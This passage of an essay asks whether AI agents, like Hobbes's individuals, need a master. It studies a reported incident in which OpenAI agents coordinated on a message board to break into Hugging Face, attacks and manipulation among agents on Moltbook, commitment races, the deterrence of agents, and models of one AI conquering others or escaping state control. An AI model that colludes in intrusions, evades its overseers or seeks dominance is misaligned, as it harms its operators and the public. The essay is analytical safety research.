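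The reasons agents gave for joining the intrusion fit this explanation. The AI analysts sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several for each agent. By their count, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. The investigators had no time to check this sorting closely. Explicit trades were rare, which suggests that agents shared findings without expecting repayment, so reciprocity seems to have done little to keep the peace among them.

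Training may also have made the agents cooperative. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Other researchers said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, so the July board may reflect a learned habit more than a spontaneous social contract. OpenAI describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to be dangerous without safeguards. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune he was "not so surprised", because collaboration between agents is an industry trend.

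If training produced this behaviour, more training could change it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. An agent trained this way would be harder to recruit for an attack, but it might also ignore another agent's hold. Distrust is Hobbes's second cause of quarrel, but it would take further evidence to show that ignoring a stranger's orders leads to attacking the stranger out of fear.

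Having little left to lose explains the agents' sacrifices better than it explains their other behaviour, such as sharing discoveries. Agents with plenty of budget shared theirs from the first evening, before most of them could have given up on their tasks.

A simpler reason may explain why the agents didn't fight. Each ran in its own isolated environment, and Wijk and colleagues describe no case of one agent forcibly shutting down another. The agents could persuade each other to take fatal risks and could spoil each other's shared files, but they seem to have had little reason to fear a sudden attack. If so, they were less vulnerable to each other than Hobbes's individuals are.

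### Agents with different owners

A population whose agents have different owners would test Hobbes's ideas better, because the owners may want incompatible things, their agents may run on rival models, and no single operator can stop them all. Some already exist. Fortune reports that Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their own agents, which coordinate through a shared message board.

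Researchers have mostly studied Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and allows only AI agents to post. People take part by running an assistant that posts for them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) notes that earlier evidence about how agents regulate each other came from simulations rather than real agent-only platforms.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, followed 27,269 agents over Moltbook's first nine days. They found 15,915 suspected attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents or extract their data. That is about one for every 30 posts and comments. Their software identified attacks by matching patterns in the text, so it may have counted some posts that only discussed attacks. Of the responses to attack posts, 17% treated the post as an interesting philosophical question, 7.5% warned others or reported it, and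 4.9% did what the attacker wanted.

Attacks made up 20% of content on the second day and then settled at about 4%. The site had fewer than 150 agents during the early peak, so a handful of them could have produced it, and the decline may not mean that the society calmed down.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the agents developed governance and economies within days. Their evidence is a count of keywords, including almost 100,000 mentions of governance, which shows how often agents talked about institutions, not whether they formed any. Nearly half of the communities that agents created died within an hour. In about 96% of the pairs that interacted, one agent replied to the other and never got a reply back. Reciprocity is unlikely to keep order among agents that hardly deal with each other.

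Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether the agents enforce any rules. *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over a month, finds that they object when others break a community's norms, even in communities that aren't their own. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds no evidence of enforcement. Agents rarely downvote posts, and an agent's reputation score has little to do with the quality of what it writes. Both findings could be right if agents complain but nothing happens to the offender, as Hobbes would have expected.

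But the complaints on Moltbook didn't lead to war either. According to *MoltNet*, hostile posts make later replies in the same thread more hostile, but agents rarely escalate personal conflicts and usually just stop responding. This may show only that they have little to defend there, since they can easily leave a dispute on a website, while Hobbes's farmer would lose his field by walking away.

Glory, Hobbes's third cause of quarrel, may play a larger role. *MoltNet* finds that agents post more after other agents have voted heavily for them. Zhang and colleagues find that attack posts score six times as high as other posts on average, but the top four received more than half of all the points that went to attack posts, so the typical attacker gained much less than the average.

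It is also unclear how many separate parties are active on Moltbook. About 13.7% of the agents Zhang and colleagues studied showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group, such as numbered names or identical posts, which suggests that one owner ran several. The largest operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity on Moltbook rises and falls with the working day in North America and Europe, so people are probably prompting many of the agents in real time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts the malicious activity on the site into 74 classes and profiles two organised spam campaigns. Some of the conflict on Moltbook is therefore between human owners who use agents as tools.

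The agents can still damage each other. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a test of agents outside Moltbook, someone who did not own an agent encouraged it to make other agents shut down. On Moltbook itself, Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like keys to online services. A working key would let a stranger spend the owner's money or get the agent's account closed. Their scan flagged 25,376 possible security problems in all, more than 8,000 of them from one agent. The researchers suspect that some owners use automated tools to collect secrets such as these keys in bulk.

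## Whether agents like Hobbes's individuals would need a master

Suppose the critics' reasons for exempting states don't apply to AI agents, because one agent can kill another in a single attack, agents have nothing like borders, and two agents may never meet again. Hobbes's conclusion that they need a master would still require four other premises. These are that the agents have no master already, that nothing else keeps order among them, that a master's threats would change what they do, and that no single agent can take control by force.

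### Who can already stop an agent

Hobbes's individuals have no one above them, but nearly every agent today depends on an operator, a host and often a developer, any of which can stop it. These are usually companies, which a court can fine or shut down. If two freight agents attacked each other within one country, they would be less like Hobbes's individuals because their operators would answer to the same courts.

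But Hobbes says in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that subjects owe a sovereign obedience only while he has the power to protect them. By that test, an operator that doesn't know what its agents are doing is a poor master. OpenAI was in that position for several days in July 2026.

Courts can't always reach operators either. Arbel and colleagues note that the person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. Operators also have a reason to hide, since they can be liable if they are linked to a misbehaving agent. Hiding is easy because starting a new instance takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity.

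In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that states are losing control altogether. One of his examples is an agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain with nobody in charge. Such an agent can hold money and buy computing power for itself, an ability that the researchers he cites call "machine sovereignty". Veitch concludes that the more of this independence agents have, the less states can regulate them.

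An agent would escape both operators and states only if no developer could withdraw its model, it earned its own money, no court could find an owner to punish, and its hosts either didn't know what they were running or were too numerous and scattered for any one government to reach. A blockchain agent might come close, but the computers it runs on are all in some country, so governments acting together could probably stop it if they cared enough to make the effort. Agents beyond all control are therefore likely to be rare for now, and much less common than agents whose masters are slow, ignorant or in different countries.

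### Order without a government

Bull denied that the absence of government always has the same result. According to *Class on Hedley Bull*, he defined order in social life as a pattern that keeps people safe from violence, their agreements honored and their property secure. Nobody has to aim at the whole pattern. The notes compare it to a perfectly competitive market, which is efficient although no trader tries to make it so.

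On this definition, some stateless societies have order. Clans and lineages enforce the rules themselves, and their powers partly overlap. Bull thought this works partly because the members share a culture, feel strong solidarity, and regard the rules as sacred or as part of nature. But he was describing groups, so his argument leaves open whether Hobbes was right about separate individuals.

The nearest thing to a clan among agents is a set of copies, or all the agents of one operator. Copies share a "culture" more fully than any human clan could, and the July agents often respected each other's holds without any penalty for ignoring them. The groups could also overlap, since the freight company's agent might run on the same model as the insurer's and in the same data centre as the port's. Such ties would restrain it only if it cared about them, and there is little evidence that current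 models do.

Training could take the place of religion. A developer can train a model to treat certain rules as beyond question, and every copy will then have the same habit, so no enforcer has to be present when the agent acts. But somebody has to choose the rules, and an agent that obeys them is safe only among others with similar training. Rival developers would therefore have to agree on the rules, and they have no common master except the governments above them.

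### Programs that read each other

People can't inspect each other's intentions, but a program can read another program's code. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that this allows cooperation where it would otherwise fail.

His example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in its experiments where two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each.

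Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of a move, and that each program can read the other's text before it acts. Both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

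In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that whoever performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. He thought only a sovereign could remove this difficulty. Tennenholtz's game removes it because each promise takes effect only if the other player has made the same one, so nobody has to go first.

The test for identical text is fragile, though, because two programs that behave in exactly the same way but differ by a single space will not cooperate with each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more tolerant kind of program, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. In practice, reading code has often gone badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) notes that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could see each other's code, analysing the code was so unreliable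 that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models may be better at reading programs, since they can judge what a program will do without a proof or an exact match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that involve chance were harder for the models to judge.

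Suppose two agents both follow the rule "cooperate if the other seems to follow this rule", and each judges the other correctly 88% of the time. By a rough calculation, they would average 2.87 each, slightly less than the 3 they would get if they always judged correctly. An agent that always defects would fool such a partner 12% of the time and average 1.48. Following the rule remains the better choice as long as the agents judge correctly more than about 63% of the time.

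In about one meeting in ten, an honest agent cooperates while its equally honest partner misreads it and defects. That rate is acceptable in trade, where the agent loses only one deal each time, but not in war. If defecting means a fatal attack, the agent is more likely to be dead than alive after seven meetings. Agents as easy to kill as Hobbes's individuals would therefore need to read each other much more accurately than agents that can recover from an attack.

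They would also need to know that the program they read is the one that acts. Tennenholtz's players hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs both. He points out that this computer needs no authority over the players, but it guarantees that nobody shows one program and runs another. Two agents on rivals' machines have no such guarantee. A third party, perhaps a host that both trust, could provide one and would need far less power than Hobbes's sovereign.

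Today's agents are also hard to inspect because their behaviour comes mostly from weights, not code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem by having models write short programs that play on their behalf. An operator could similarly have a model draft a rule, then let the rule make the decision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that this kind of mutual transparency has yet to find practical uses.

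Deception has been a smaller problem in experiments so far than one might expect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to write code that would mislead their opponents, but these agents did little better than their opponents. All the agents ran on the same model, however, and an agent that is good at deception might do better against one that is bad at reading code.

More capable agents may also cooperate less when nothing binds them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark that tested repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways to sustain cooperation between language models. In single encounters, the stronger reasoners defected more readily. If that holds more widely, agents will need such arrangements more as they improve.

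### Promises, threats and races to commit

Program equilibrium can also sustain agreements that are very unfavorable to one side. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others can't stop it from getting. In the example, a player can always get 1 by defecting, so any achievable outcome worth at least 1 to both players can be sustained.

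Suppose player A demands that B always cooperate, while A cooperates only 40% of the time. A then gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If B refuses, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B does better to accept. This bargain is as stable as the fair one, which gives each player 3.

So each player has a reason to announce its demand first. If both announce at once, and B demands the same privileges for itself, the programs don't match and both players get 1. Hammond and colleagues call this danger a "commitment race". It would be worse among agents that can bind themselves within milliseconds, before either learns what the other has committed to.

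Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. Software may be able to do this better than people. For example, an AI system could commit itself to erasing whatever someone tells it in confidence, whereas a person can't forget at will.

But anything that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims are more likely to pay if the criminal can commit to unlocking the files afterwards. An agent could likewise commit to destroying a rival's data unless the rival handed over computing time.

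Commitments can also go wrong by accident. The Soviet Union built a system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack disabled its leaders. The automatic response made the threat credible, but it would have made a mistaken launch hard to stop. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Because a threat is more credible when no human can intervene, operators have an incentive to leave such decisions to agents.

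Agents that can't commit also have problems. One theory of the First World War, which Hammond and colleagues cite, is that Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia couldn't convincingly promise not to use it later. An agent on a weaker model is in Russia's position. Its operator can replace the model next month, so a rival can infer little from the present model's promises about how its successor will behave.

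Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, so that they can earn reputations as sellers do on online marketplaces. This would help only if a cheat couldn't escape a bad reputation by taking a new identifier. The July agents made their own digital keys, and nothing stopped them from making more. Some institution would have to make new identifiers harder to get, by keeping a register or demanding a deposit. It could be quite weak and still restore much of the reciprocity that lasting states enjoy. But it would punish cheats by excluding them, which would not deter an agent that intends to destroy everyone it deals with.

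### Whether threats move an agent

Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace mainly through fear of punishment. Veitch claims this can't work on autonomous AI, which he says is neither motivated by sanctions nor susceptible to them.

Veitch's reasoning starts from how law sorts the conduct of legal persons into legal and illegal. When a company copies texts from the web to train a model, a court can decide whether that was legal. But the trained model is not a legal person, and Veitch thinks that concepts like intention and responsibility don't apply to what it then decides for itself. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for conduct that the law can't classify as either legal or illegal.

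Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that an agent already changes its plans when a tool is missing or a machine is slow, and that a fine or the loss of its assets would be one more obstacle. The penalty only has to get in the way of the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn about it while working. The agent doesn't have to respect the law or be conscious, and they point out that even *E. coli* bacteria turn away from toxins. They invite sceptics to try their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

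Arbel and colleagues have a better argument than Veitch. Veitch may be right that the law has no category for an agent's decisions, but losses could still change how the agent behaves. A horse learns to avoid an electric fence without being a legal person. Arbel and colleagues' simulation is weaker support, because a model that reads about a fine may only be writing what a person in a story would do.

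Threats might still fail to deter some agents, because those agents will be gone by the time the penalty arrives. In Arbel and colleagues' story, for example, some of the models involved no longer exist when the FBI arrives. An instance that will close in an hour loses nothing from a punishment next month unless it cares about something that lasts longer. The July agents that volunteered for "permadeath" had little budget left to lose. Hobbes, by contrast, could assume that nearly everyone wants to stay alive.

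Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and would lose 100 if it were punished. If there is a 5% chance that punishment arrives before its instance ends, it expects to lose 5 and will cheat. If the chance is 20%, it expects to lose 20 and won't. A master over agents must therefore act quickly or punish something that outlives the instance, such as the operator's account or, under the proposal of Arbel and colleagues, the assets of an A-corp.

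To deter, a threat also has to be worth carrying out. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a powerful AI that wants zinc and can either buy it from people or steal it. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but would rather buy than steal and be punished. People then decide whether to punish a theft. If punishing costs them more than the theft did, they will let it pass, and the AI, expecting this, will steal. The threat of punishment therefore deters only thefts serious enough to be worth punishing.

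A master can also control an agent without threats, as when a host turns off the machine it runs on. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes a servant, who has promised to obey in return for his life and the freedom of his body, from a captive in chains, who has promised nothing and does no wrong if he escapes or kills his captor. An agent that doesn't respond to threats could have a master only as the captive does, and that master could never safely stop watching it.

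### Rule by the strongest

Hobbes thought conquest was a legitimate way to acquire a sovereign. He compares the conquered with people who choose a ruler by agreement, writing that "in both cases they do it for fear", and he gives both kinds of ruler the same rights. But a conqueror's rights come from the promise of the defeated to obey, not from victory alone. If one AI agent could overpower all the others, it might become their master whether or not they needed one.

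In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that one AI will come to dominate rather than several surviving, which they call the polarity problem. The agents they consider plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves, so they are far more ambitious than a freight agent.

In the simplest version, the first AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second tries to get a defence ready in time. The first AI wins if

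attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. The time that each takes to mature drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. Suppose that the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. Since 6 is less than 63, the first AI wins. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the second AI has its defence ready after 18 days and survives.

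A series of temporary advantages seems more likely than one conquest. Open models are currently months behind closed ones, while the fastest measured attacks take hours. In the theoretical model, those figures would give the leader an easy win if it attacked. But that model assumes that the defender starts from nothing and that a finished defence stops every later attack. In present networks, defences exist before a new AI model appears, and they can fail later. AISI's "Zero Energy" network held against one AI model and then fell to its successors.

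Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let both AIs choose whether to attack, defend or do other things. The leader will usually attack unless failure would be very bad for it. Attacking is less attractive if an AI isn't sure whether it is ahead, because it then does better to defend in case someone else strikes first. Attacking is also less attractive if there are many AIs, because an attacker has to defeat them all to be safe. In one of their examples, the chance of beating a single rival is at least 92%. If the fights were independent and the chance exactly 92%, an attacker would beat 20 such rivals only about 19% of the time. Rivals that shared a flaw would be easier to defeat together.

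Not knowing who is stronger leads Hobbes's individuals to war, but it leads these AIs to defend themselves, because they can build defences that work. Hobbes's individuals have no protection once they fall asleep. Whether uncertainty makes agents less likely to attack therefore depends on how well they can defend themselves, which the tests on simulated networks don't establish.

The model also leaves out surrender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs won't bargain, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight when each can gain by misrepresenting its strength, or when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A stronger AI would still gain by attacking a weaker one that had made concessions, so the weaker one has no reason to concede. On this assumption, the winner disables every agent that could have been its subject, so it doesn't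 become a sovereign. This could change if the agents could read each other's code. The weaker one might then prove that it would obey, and the stronger one might prove that it would spare the weaker.

Thompson gives reasons why a very strong AI might prefer living subjects. His model is about AI and people, and he considers three situations in which people can't punish the AI.

1. People can move to a rival AI's territory. The local AI then takes only part of what they produce, because otherwise they would leave.
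2. People can't leave, but the AI expects to rule them for a long time. It taxes them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything produce less the next year.
3. The AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce only enough for themselves, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more, since it can't steal what doesn't exist yet.

The second case depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose taking everything is worth 10 now and 1 in every later year, while a tax is worth 4 every year. Taxing is better if the AI values next year's gains at more than two-thirds of this year's. Thompson expects an AI with backups to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it cares only about the short term. He also warns that training AI systems to have short-term goals, which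 some researchers recommend for safety, could make powerful ones more destructive.

These restraints would work differently if the weaker party were also an agent. Leaving could be easier, since an agent with its own weights can start again on another host, while a farmer has to abandon his land. But the weak agent's work protects it less. People produce zinc that the AI would otherwise have to spend effort getting. If a strong agent captures the machine on which a weak one runs, it can delete the weak agent and run a copy of itself there, which will probably do the work better. The weak agent is worth keeping only if it has something its conqueror can't copy or seize, such as a customer's trust.

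It is also doubtful that a leading agent would be patient. If it expects a better model to overtake it within months, it has little reason to care about the tax it could collect next year. Backups don't help, because they preserve an agent that will no longer be the strongest.

### A master over agents or over their operators

Hobbes's individuals act for themselves, so a master would have to rule them directly to keep the peace. AI agents act for operators, so a government could keep the peace among them by ruling only the operators. If a freight company's agent attacked a port's agent, for example, the government would fine the company, which would then restrain its agent.

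Arbel and colleagues think holding only operators liable can't be enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The company can choose its staff carefully and supervise them, but it can't know what each one is planning. The employee does know, and can prevent the murders by not committing them. Operators are in a similar position to Wal-Mart, since an agent makes many decisions they never see, and checking every one would cost more than the agent saves.

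Whether a master over the operators is enough depends on how independent the agents are. The operator of an agent that rebooks shipments can limit what it is able to do by giving it access only to the booking site, so a master over operators has enough control. But if an agent runs for months, spends its own budget and starts its own helpers, a master who can reach only the operator will often act too late.

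Rule through operators also stops at national borders. If the freight company and the port are in different countries, each answers to its own government, but no common power rules both governments. Whether anyone restrains the agents then depends on relations between the governments. The critics' reasons for exempting states apply again here, because states may be durable enough to settle such a dispute calmly even though the agents are not. Settling it would be harder if neither government could tell whether the attack was a company's mistake or the other government's policy. When governments run the agents themselves, no court has authority over the operator.

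Agents may also need a master to protect people. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, along with conflict, as a way groups of AI agents can fail, because people don't want them to cooperate in some settings, such as markets. The July agents divided up work and mostly got along, which helped them break into Hugging Face. By Hobbes's argument, little would be wrong with such a population, because its members weren't at war.

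Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. Suppose any such AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has only that chance. If there are a hundred, about ten should be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form coalitions with some of the rest. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that a long war among the AIs could kill people as bystanders. On their view, it would be dangerous for one AI to end that war by conquering the others, whereas an authority that people control would preserve the advantage of having several AIs. Hobbes's argument gives no reason to prefer either kind of master, because it requires only that the master be strong enough to keep the peace.
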